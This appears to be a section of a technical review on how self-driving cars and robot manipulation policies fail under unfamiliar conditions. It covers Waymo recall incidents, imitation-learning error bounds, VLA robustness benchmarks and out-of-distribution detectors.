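Waymo describes 13 such incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The software hadn't recognised the signs, which makes this a perception failure. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

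On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking the next lane as closed and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first problem might detect the cones but drive through them to avoid a lorry drifting towards it, while a car with the second wouldn't know the lane was closed. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven had each problem.

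The May incidents also show the limit of the April changes. Information about planned closures helps a car avoid a ramp it shouldn't take, but it does much less to keep a car already on an open freeway from swerving into the next lane.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19 and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

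The June remedy was broader than the April one, covering both possible causes and adding a response for uncertain cases, but it still wasn't enough. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Reuters reports the ban in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then halted freeway driving throughout the US, and on November 19 it filed another recall for cars that may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it.

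Waymo said in a statement that this happens in unusual circumstances and had caused no reported collisions or injuries. It was still working on the remedy. It didn't explain in the statement whether the software missed the closures, ranked them below another hazard or failed in some new way. The recurrence could mean that the June changes did little, or that they worked for most closures but not for some unusual ones. Waymo hasn't published the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, which would help to show which explanation is right.

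Driver-assistance systems may have trouble with closures too. Late on October 13, 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed stretch of freeway. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* says investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active. Until they examine the car's logs, the crash isn't evidence about what its software detected.

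### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on November 19 over how its cars handle intersections where a person is directing traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

From that description, the difficulty came when the car could no longer see the officer. It doesn't seem to have misread the officer's signal. Suppose an officer waves a car forward, then raises a hand to stop it while a passing bus blocks the car's view. If the software keeps following the last signal it detected, the car may drive into cross traffic. If it discards that signal as soon as the officer disappears, the car may go back to following a traffic light that the officer has overruled. Slowing down when the officer disappears would be more cautious, but stopping in the middle of the junction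 could be dangerous too.

Waymo hasn't said which of these its car did, whether anyone was hurt, or whether the fault lay in tracking the officer or in the rule for what to do next. It completed the update on November 6, so it is too early to know whether it works.

The case combines two common situations, encountering a police officer and having a large vehicle block the view. A dataset could contain many examples of each and still have almost none in which a large vehicle hides an officer halfway through giving a direction.

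### Water detected but misjudged

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, Waymo reports that the car detected flood water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), and nobody was hurt.

The camera and other sensors had provided the warning, so training the detector on more flood images might not have prevented this failure. The software had to decide what to do without knowing how deep the water was. Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to identify an object and makes a collision less severe, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter.

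A simple calculation shows why a small chance of deep water can justify stopping. Let p be the probability that the car can't cross, C the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping for water that was shallow. The car should stop when

p × C > (1 − p) × S

If losing the car is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 0.1%. Losing the car would be far worse with passengers inside. An unnecessary stop is also worse on a fast road, because another driver may hit the car from behind. Waymo hasn't said what probability its software gave to deep water or how it weighed these outcomes.

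Waymo could also have kept the car off the road by acting on flood warnings, which doesn't require the car to estimate water depth. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect allows vehicle to* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day.

Waymo added operating restrictions on the day of the incident, and HeadTopics reports that the company removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas. These measures narrow the cars' operational design domain, but they can work only where a forecast or map identifies the danger. A burst water main on a dry day could still put a car in front of deep water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

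### One power cut, many stopped cars

A fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that the cars delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to continue. The blackout produced a surge of these requests, and cars waited while staff worked through them. According to this account, the cars recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule, but were delayed because many needed confirmation at the same time.

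A company that plans for average demand can be badly short of staff when many cars need help at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute. Staff receive 100 requests an hour, which keeps fewer than two people busy on average. If a blackout makes every car ask for help every five minutes, staff receive 12,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 200 people to handle them. Cars that rarely request help in tests can therefore still cause gridlock, because tests on separate days don't show what happens when every car needs help at the same time.

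Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer confirmations from remote staff. This addresses a cause that the company can now recognise, but a mobile network failure or an earthquake could produce the same surge in requests, and might also cut the cars off from the staff who answer them.

The freeway incidents had a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with five cars failing in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. A fleet running the same software can repeat one mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes, so some of them would notice the cones.

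### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's path.

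The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it calculated that a crash was imminent, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber changed the software but later sold the project without running a driverless service, so the fix never had a large test.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which usually makes the road safer after a minor crash. In this case, the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and injured her further.

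Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision. California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. As with Uber, nobody found out how well the repair would have worked in slightly different accidents.

Cruise and Waymo had both given their cars a reasonable rule about getting out of the way. In the Cruise accident and Waymo's first school-bus failures, a misreading of the situation triggered that rule when the car should have stayed where it was.

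### Whether a software fix covers the next case

A fleet can adopt a fix much faster than human drivers can learn one. Waymo updated every affected car in 12 days for the school-bus recall and in 13 for the June construction recall. But a software release had also spread the school-bus defect through the fleet, and the last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event. Fast updates help only to the extent that the fix also works in situations the engineers hadn't examined.

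Waymo's narrow remedy stopped its software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company made other improvements around school buses, but in its report it mentioned no change for other cases where clearing the way could conflict with a duty to wait, such as when an ambulance is behind a car at a pedestrian crossing. Engineers could look for the general conflict and not just the reported example, though a very broad rule such as "never move while the law requires a stop" could leave an ambulance stuck.

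Better recognition should in principle cover more new cases than a single rule, since a detector that has learned many kinds of closure may recognise one it hasn't seen. Even so, Waymo's record on construction zones is discouraging. It changed its operations after the Phoenix incidents, changed both recognition and priorities after those in the Bay Area, and had to file another recall within five months of returning to freeways. The latest incidents may have new causes, which would fit Koopman's view that the risk comes from many separate surprises, each accounting for only a small part of it.

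Keeping cars away from a danger is the most dependable fix, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. But the company then can't provide the service it wanted to. Waymo returned its cars to freeways twice this year, relying each time on their ability to handle unfamiliar closures, and each time cars entered closed lanes again.

Companies can at least prevent old failures from returning by simulating each one in tests of every new release. Engineers call a loss of performance after an update a regression. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how it defines and measures regressions, because the term appears often in Tesla's documents about poor visibility. A simulated school-bus stop that included the full wait, with the bus's arm still out, might have exposed Waymo's defect before September 2025. Engineers would also have to vary the bus's position, the traffic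 behind the car and the length of the stop to test more than the original event.

A failure that nobody records cannot be turned into a test. Austin's school district collected evidence of Waymo cars passing its buses and complained when the violations continued, which helped reveal that Waymo's fix was incomplete. Road workers and pedestrians rarely have cameras or an organisation counting incidents for them. Waymo could be right that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers even if failures of this kind continue, because most of the incidents in its recall reports injured nobody and would hardly change an injury rate.

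## How manipulation policies fail when the scene changes

Self-driving companies file public reports when their cars fail on real roads, but most of the evidence on robot arms comes from simulators and laboratories, where researchers change part of a scene and count how often a policy still completes its task. Small changes can greatly reduce the success rate, partly because a policy trained on demonstrations rarely learns what to do after a mistake.

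### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a person demonstrates picking up a mug 200 times, always lowering the gripper straight over the handle. The trained policy then lowers it a centimetre too far to the left. No demonstration shows the gripper there, so the next camera image differs slightly from the training images and the next command is less reliable. If that command moves the gripper further off course, the following image differs even more.

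Even a low error rate is a problem in a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 200 steps without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much such errors can hurt performance. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions at step t, in the situations the demonstrator reaches. Let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure).

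Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the demonstrator, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and that step and all later ones cost 1 each. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = εT²

Doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the bound. At an error rate of 0.01%, the bound allows 4 extra failed steps in a 200-step task and 16 in a 400-step task. At 1%, it is useless as a limit because it allows 400 failed steps in a 200-step task, but the worst case can be calculated directly. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, about 114 of the 200 steps fail on average, compared with 2 if each mistake affects only its own step.

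Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow this fast in some problems. They also describe an easier case, in which the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u. The policy's extra cost is then at most uεT, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. For example, an arm can try again after missing an upright mug, but not after knocking it off the table.

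This better bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. Ordinary demonstrations don't cover many of those situations, so Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method that collects the demonstrator's corrections there.

A change of scene raises the error rate from the first step. If moving the camera doubles the rate from 1% to 2% per step, the share of 200-step runs without an error falls from 13% to about 2%.

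Many recent policies reduce the number of decisions by choosing several actions at once. With ten actions per decision, a 200-step task needs 20 decisions. If each decision had a 1% chance of error, 82% of runs would be free of errors. But the arm then follows a bad decision for ten steps before the policy can respond to a new image.

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well policies cope with small errors in movement by adding noise to the actions of π0, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, in simulated tasks. Its success rate fell to 52.4% at a noise level of 2.5% and to zero at 5%. They suggest that errors accumulated as in the quadratic bound. That is plausible, but the noise may also have made the arm too imprecise to grasp anything, even if the policy handled unfamiliar positions well.

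### LIBERO-Plus and seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks on which many VLA models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed the tasks in seven ways and tested ten released models: OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages cover all ten models, four of which are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it, so they give that design a lot of weight.

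| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| View from the external camera | 28.5 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Image noise or blur | 50.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
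| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Background textures | 67.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Some changes were modest, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others could move it to twice its original distance or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene. The averages in the table combine these cases, so they don't show the effect of a small knock to a camera.

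Changes to the camera and the starting pose probably matter most because, unlike a change in wall colour, they alter which movement is right for a given image. A new starting pose also puts the arm off the recorded paths before the policy has made any errors.

With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs when the external view changed, compared with 16.8% without one. The test favours wrist cameras, though, because it changed only the external view. A knock that bent the wrist camera's mount might lower the success rate just as much.

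The wrist camera also seems to explain why some models performed well under new lighting. Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's images with black frames, and three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs. When they blacked out both views, success fell almost to zero. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA use only the external view, and changes in lighting lowered their success rates by 50 to 72 points.

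Adding unfamiliar objects to the table only slightly reduced the performance of π0, π0-FAST and three other models, but moving the target object reduced it much more. The models may have partly memorised where to reach. A model that had done so could still score high on the original LIBERO tasks, because the target object is close to where it was in training.

### Instructions that made little difference

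Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest loss in the table. To check whether the loss was relatively small because the models understand different wordings of the same request, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks and got much worse only on the long tasks.

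When the models were asked for a different object in the same scene, for example with "pick up the tomato sauce" in place of "pick up the alphabet soup", their success rate dropped nearly to zero. They tended to carry on with the original task, apparently because they had learned to identify the task from the scene instead of the instruction.

Fei and colleagues' experiments show that a policy can have a high success rate while barely using its instructions, which matters when a person wants the robot to do something different in a familiar scene. They conclude in their abstract that models tend to ignore instructions "completely", but this is too strong for all ten models. OpenVLA lost 50 points when the wording changed, so the instructions clearly affected it.

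### Combinations and newer models

In ordinary use, several things may change together. If image noise and lighting had independent effects on OpenVLA-OFT, each would remove its usual share of successes, and the expected success rate with both would be

0.767 × 0.858 / 0.971 = 68%

Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes and found that performance was consistently worse than predicted from the scores on each change separately. Good scores on individual changes can therefore overstate how well a policy will perform in a new room.

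Training on varied scenes fixed some of the weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs from altered LIBERO scenes. Its success rate with a changed camera view rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same system altered the scenes for both training and testing, so the camera result may not carry over to other kinds of camera change.

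Newer models handle changes in starting pose much better. In *IronMan*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a policy on a pretrained video model and restricted how much visual detail reaches the part that chooses actions. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, it succeeded in 75.9% of runs with a changed pose, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, and in 79.1% of runs overall, compared with 69.6%. But a higher overall score can hide a new weakness. With new background textures, the policy succeeded in only 64.4% of runs, compared with 93.3% for OpenVLA-OFT.

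A policy trained only on clean scenes can fail almost completely in others. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 2,500 clean-scene demonstrations from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. One model, Fast-WAM, succeeded in 77.8% of runs in clean scenes but only 1.9% in randomised ones. Another, IronMan, fell from 79.4% to 12.1%.

*ST-WAM* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-WAM scored about 92% in both clean and randomised scenes when its training set also included 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes. The extra data made the training set eleven times as large, so the variety of scenes may not explain the whole gain, but it probably explains why the gap between clean and randomised scenes closed. Because the policy had trained on randomised scenes, its score on them is also much weaker evidence of robustness than the same score would be without that training.

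### Where a long household task breaks

Most of these tests record only whether the robot finished the task. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also recorded how much of the task it completed. The study used GR00T N1.5, a VLA model from Nvidia, in four simulated kitchen tasks: putting a pan and sponge in a sink to soak, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce.

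Each task had 20 starting situations. The policy attempted each one unchanged and under 12 changed conditions, for 1,040 runs in all. Each changed run had the same objects, starting positions and random seed as the unchanged run it was compared with, so any difference in outcome had to come from the change. The policy succeeded in 73.8% of the unchanged runs.

In the table, "lost" runs succeeded without the change and failed with it, and "gained" runs did the opposite. The last column gives the share of lost runs in which the robot didn't complete even the first stage of the task.

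| Change | Success (%) | Lost, out of 80 | Gained, out of 80 | Lost runs that failed at the first stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80% | 72.5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Light at 60% | 76.2 | 5 | 7 | 40 |
| Light at 40% | 71.3 | 10 | 8 | 50 |
| External camera turned by up to 2° | 73.8 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| External camera turned by up to 6° | 55.0 | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| External camera turned by up to 10° | 60.0 | 18 | 7 | 28 |
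| Robot's base moved, typically by about 2 cm and 2° | 66.3 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Base moved by about 5 cm and 5° | 58.8 | 19 | 7 | 32 |
| Base moved by about 10 cm and 10° | 47.5 | 24 | 3 | 33 |
| Mild blur | 55.0 | 22 | 7 | 36 |
| Moderate blur | 22.5 | 44 | 3 | 59 |
| Strong blur | 0.0 | 59 | 0 | 100 |

Blur reduced performance the most, and stronger blur stopped the robot earlier. With mild blur, about a third of the failed runs ended at the first stage. With strong blur, all of them did, so the robot never got the pan into the sink or turned on the water. The blur affected every camera, including the one on the wrist, so the policy had no clear view.

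The robot usually got further when the camera was turned. With turns of up to 6 degrees, most failures in the pan and sink-rinsing tasks came at the third and last stage. In the pan task, the pan and sponge were in the sink by then, but the water wasn't on. In the lettuce task, the robot failed earlier, when turning on the water or starting to wash the lettuce.

The last completed stage doesn't show when the trouble began. A robot might put the pan down where it blocks the way to the tap, and the record would show a failure at the tap. The differences between conditions also rest on few runs. Mild blur and a 6-degree camera turn each lowered success by 18.8 points, and Wang, Liu and colleagues contrast the two conditions' first-stage failure rates of 36% (8 of 22 runs) and 19% (4 of 21), but this difference could easily be chance.

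Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees left the success rate unchanged at 73.8%, but pairing the runs shows that four successes became failures and four failures became successes. Apparently, some of the policy's successes and failures were so marginal that a tiny change in the image could reverse them.

These results come from one policy on tasks it already did fairly well. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried 16 tasks and kept the four in which GR00T N1.5 succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. They also tried two other released models on those four tasks. With nothing changed, SmolVLA succeeded in 1 of 40 runs and π0 in 2 of 40. Most of the model and task combinations they tried were already too difficult in the familiar scene.

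### Predictions that drift back to the training scene

Some newer policies, called world action models, learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The idea is that a model that can predict how a drawer slides open should be better at opening one. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave two of these models, both trained only on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus images with a new background, new lighting or a new camera position. As the predicted video went on, it drifted back towards the look of the LIBERO scenes.

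In what researchers call Training-Distribution Hallucination, a model predicts a video that replaces parts of the actual scene with scenery from its training data. For example, given an image of a mug on a dark stone counter, the model might predict a video in which the counter turns into the wooden table it was trained on. The researchers checked 180 predictions by eye and found clear cases in 70.6%.

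The hallucinations show how strongly the training scenes influence a model, but they may not cause the robot's failures. The paper doesn't compare success rates for runs with and without hallucinations. Fast-WAM doesn't predict future images when it controls a robot, and it still lost almost half its successes on LIBERO-Plus.

Wang, Hu and colleagues suspect that these failures stem from how the models represent images. The models compress each image into a code from which they can reconstruct the pixels, so the code has to record wall colour and lighting along with the position of the gripper. The features of the pretrained network DINOv3 depend less on details like wall colour and lighting.

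To compare DINOv3's features with the compressed codes, the researchers collected 290 sets of three images. One image showed the starting position, another showed the same position with different lighting, background or other visual conditions, and the third showed the end of the task in the original conditions. A useful representation should treat the two starting images as more alike than images of the start and end. DINOv3's features did so in 95.2% of the sets, and the compressed codes did so in 60.0%.

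The ST-WAM model learns to predict both compressed codes and DINOv3 features, and it also uses DINOv3 features from the last few moments to keep track of the task. On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 51.5% when predicting only the compressed codes, 39.7% with only DINOv3 features, and 66.4% with both. Adding the recent history raised it to 72.8%. DINOv3 features alone probably leave out fine detail that the arm needs for precise movements.

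### Tests on real arms

Wang, Hu and colleagues then tested three models on a real arm with five tasks, including arranging flowers, scooping beans and hanging up a mug. Each model learned from 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded under the same visual conditions. The table shows success rates over 150 trials per condition, 30 for each task.

| Condition | π0 (%) | Fast-WAM (%) | ST-WAM (%) |
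|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 47.3 | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| New tabletop | 33.3 | 27.3 | 66.0 |
| New lighting | 40.7 | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| Objects with a new appearance | 35.3 | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| All three changes | 22.0 | 15.3 | 48.0 |
| Average of the changed conditions | 32.8 | 25.8 | 61.5 |

The paper's headline result is that ST-WAM succeeded more than twice as often as Fast-WAM under the same visual changes, 61.5% versus 25.8%. ST-WAM's success rate still fell 17.8 points when the scene changed, and with all three changes it failed in more than half its trials.

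Fast-WAM scored 17 points higher than π0 in the familiar scene but lower in every changed scene, including one with a different tablecloth. A team that tested the two models only in the familiar scene would have picked the one that did worse when the scene changed.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in Fast-WAM on different robots. They scored each trial from 0 to 10 for partial progress and converted the averages to a 100-point scale. A new tabletop lowered Fast-WAM's score from about 67 to 6 and IronMan's from 91 to 57. They ran only 10 trials per task in each condition, but a 61-point fall is too large to attribute to chance. Each team was comparing its own model with Fast-WAM, so their shared finding about Fast-WAM's weakness is more convincing than either team's result showing that its own model did better.

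### How well simulation predicts real failures

Three of these models have results for changed lighting and changed backgrounds, both in simulation and on the real arm. Their success rates in familiar scenes differ widely, so the next table gives the percentage of that rate each model kept after the change. For example, π0's success rate on the real arm fell from 47.3% to 40.7% under new lighting, so it kept 86%.

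| Model | Lighting, simulated (%) | Lighting, real (%) | Background, simulated (%) | Background, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90 | 86 | 86 | 70 |
| Fast-WAM | 80 | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| ST-WAM | 94 | 88 | 75 | 83 |

Both in simulation and on the real arm, Fast-WAM was the most fragile of the three policies, and a new background did more harm than new lighting. Simulation was less reliable for predicting the size of the loss. New lighting reduced Fast-WAM's successes by a fifth in simulation but by almost half on the real arm.

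Real changes in lighting may be harder to handle than simulated ones because they affect more of the image. GR00T N1.5 lost only 2.5 points with the simulated light at 40%, but the simulator only scaled the brightness of its lamps. In a real room, dimmer light can also bring the noise, longer exposures and reflections that affect cameras at night. The simulated loss could also have been as large as 12.5 points, given the margin of error.

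In LIBERO-Plus, performance fell most when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed, but neither Wang, Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied these in their real-robot tests. Their results therefore support the simulated findings on lighting and background but can't confirm those on camera and starting pose.

### Unusual items in warehouses

Warehouse robots handle a far wider range of objects than any of these laboratory arms. The ARMBench dataset, published in 2023, covers more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different objects in one Amazon warehouse, so at least 145,000 of the objects must have been picked only once. If the picks were a random sample, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next object is new would be 62% or more.

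Most new objects don't create new problems, because a robot can pick up an unfamiliar book much as it picked up the last one. Difficult items tend to differ from familiar ones in how they look to sensors or behave when handled. A depth camera may measure the shelf behind a clear bottle instead of the bottle. A bag of rice changes shape as the gripper closes, and a torn box can open in mid-air.

None of the experiments on simulated and laboratory arms measured how often such items defeat a robot in daily use, or how often a person has to step in. Outsiders also have much less public information about these robots' failures than about those of self-driving cars. Waymo had to file a recall report when its cars entered closed lanes, but a robot that drops a parcel leaves no such public record.

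An operator's overall success rate can hide rare failures, just as a car's average error can. If 2% of items are transparent, a robot that fails on half of them and on 0.5% of everything else still succeeds 98.5% of the time. Yet two thirds of its failures involve transparent items. To detect this pattern, the operator would have to record the type of item at each failed pick and each call for help.

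## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failures while the robot runs

No training set covers everything a robot will encounter, so engineers add monitors, programs that run alongside the robot and raise an alarm when something seems wrong. A monitor can check whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the model's output is wrong, or whether the task is failing. An alarm that correctly detects one of these problems can still be misleading about the others.

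Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested a simulated policy that uses two mobile arms to close a box. When they changed the size and proportions of the box beyond those in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Monitors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes flagged every run with a new box, including the successful ones. Unfamiliarity was therefore a poor predictor of failure. The policy also failed in 9% of runs with familiar boxes.

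A model can also be wrong without the task failing, as when a car mislabels the night sky but stays in its lane.

### Scores for a single input

A classifier gives each class k a raw score, zₖ, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into confidence values:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest monitor flags an input when the largest pₖ is below a threshold. Another uses the energy of the logits:

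E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose one image produces logits of 12, 6 and 6, and another produces 6, 0 and 0. The largest softmax value is 99.5% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −12 and −6, so an energy threshold can separate the two images.

Both scores fail when the model is confidently wrong. If a model has learned that yellow means a road sign, a worker in a yellow jacket may produce a large logit for "sign", which gives a high softmax value and a low energy. Even in conditions that ACDC's networks were trained on, softmax confidence was no better at flagging ambiguous pixels than assuming full confidence everywhere.

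Distance scores use the network's internal features instead of its final answer. Let f be the feature vector of the new input, μ_c the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

d = min over c of √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

This measures distance relative to normal variation, so a deviation of 10 is large for a feature that usually varies by 1 but ordinary for one that usually varies by 10. The formula treats each class as one cloud of points, so it works poorly for a class such as cars if side views and front views form separate clouds. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by averaging the distance from f to the k closest training examples, but the robot has to store and search the training examples.

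Feature distances are unreliable when the features omit what makes an object unusual. A network trained to separate cars from pedestrians may give a sofa on the road almost the same features as a car. But a harmless new tablecloth may change the features a lot.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. Engineers can measure how much its M members disagree with

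D = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₘ is the set of class probabilities from network m. If one network gives 99% to "pedestrian" and another gives 99% to "sign", D is 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both give 50% to each class, D is zero because their predictions are identical, even though both are uncertain. But networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut, and then they all make the same confident error. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

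In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these problems are inherent in the scores. A model can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a blurred figure at dusk, and an input's features can be far from those of the training data without the input being out-of-distribution. Larger models, combined scores and training on examples of unusual inputs don't remove this mismatch between what the scores measure and whether an input is out-of-distribution. For a robot, mistaking uncertainty for unfamiliarity can be harmless, since an uncertain view of a familiar street is also a reason to slow down. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous because the detector doesn't flag them.

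### Unknown objects on the road

Researchers test some of these scores on street images containing objects that the segmentation network has no class for. Fishyscapes has a Static set, with objects pasted into street scenes, and a Lost and Found set, with real objects on real roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan includes RoadAnomaly21, whose unknown objects are part of the original photographs and fall outside Cityscapes' 19 classes, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). The survey also covers Spotting the Unexpected, a newer dataset that extends the task to three dimensions.

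The next table gives Fishyscapes results from *OoDDINO* (2025). By convention, the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when its threshold is set to find 95% of the unknown-object pixels. AP is average precision.

| Method | Year | False positives, Static (%) | AP, Static | False positives, Lost and Found (%) | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2017 | 23.31 | 26.77 | 10.36 | 40.34 |
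| Mahalanobis distance | 2018 | 11.70 | 27.37 | 11.24 | 56.57 |
| PEBAL | 2022 | 1.52 | 92.08 | 4.76 | 58.81 |
| RPL | 2023 | 0.85 | 92.46 | 2.52 | 70.61 |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 0.27 | 95.26 | 0.06 | 93.12 |

On real objects, the drop in false-positive rate from 2.52% to 0.06% reduces the number of wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image from about 50,000 to about 1,200. This is a large improvement, although the figures come from the team that built the best method in the table.

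Not all newer methods reach that level. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds features from a model trained on images and text to an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly. It raised AP on the Lost and Found validation images from 46.0 to 69.5 and on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points. The 69.5 is well below OoDDINO's 93.1, but the two papers may not have used the same images. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores whole objects as well as pixels, and on the object measure, Mask2Anomaly's average overlap with the objects in RoadAnomaly21 was 60.4 out of 100.

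These benchmarks cover only some rare scenarios, because many dangerous scenes contain no unknown object. A closed freeway lane, for example, consists of familiar road, cones and signs. In San Antonio, Waymo's car had already detected the flood water, so a better anomaly score wouldn't have made it stop.

### Asking a vision-language model about the scene

A vision-language model can in principle recognise an odd combination of ordinary things, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry, but getting an answer in time is difficult. When Agia and colleagues sent robot videos to GPT-4o over the internet, answers took 14.0 seconds on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 194 metres in that time.

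The model also needed video to distinguish failures from successes. GPT-4o reported failure in every run of the box-closing task when given a single image. With video, it detected 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer or smaller model running on board could respond much faster. However, BLIP-2 also took more than two seconds per decision in the VISTA driving tests.

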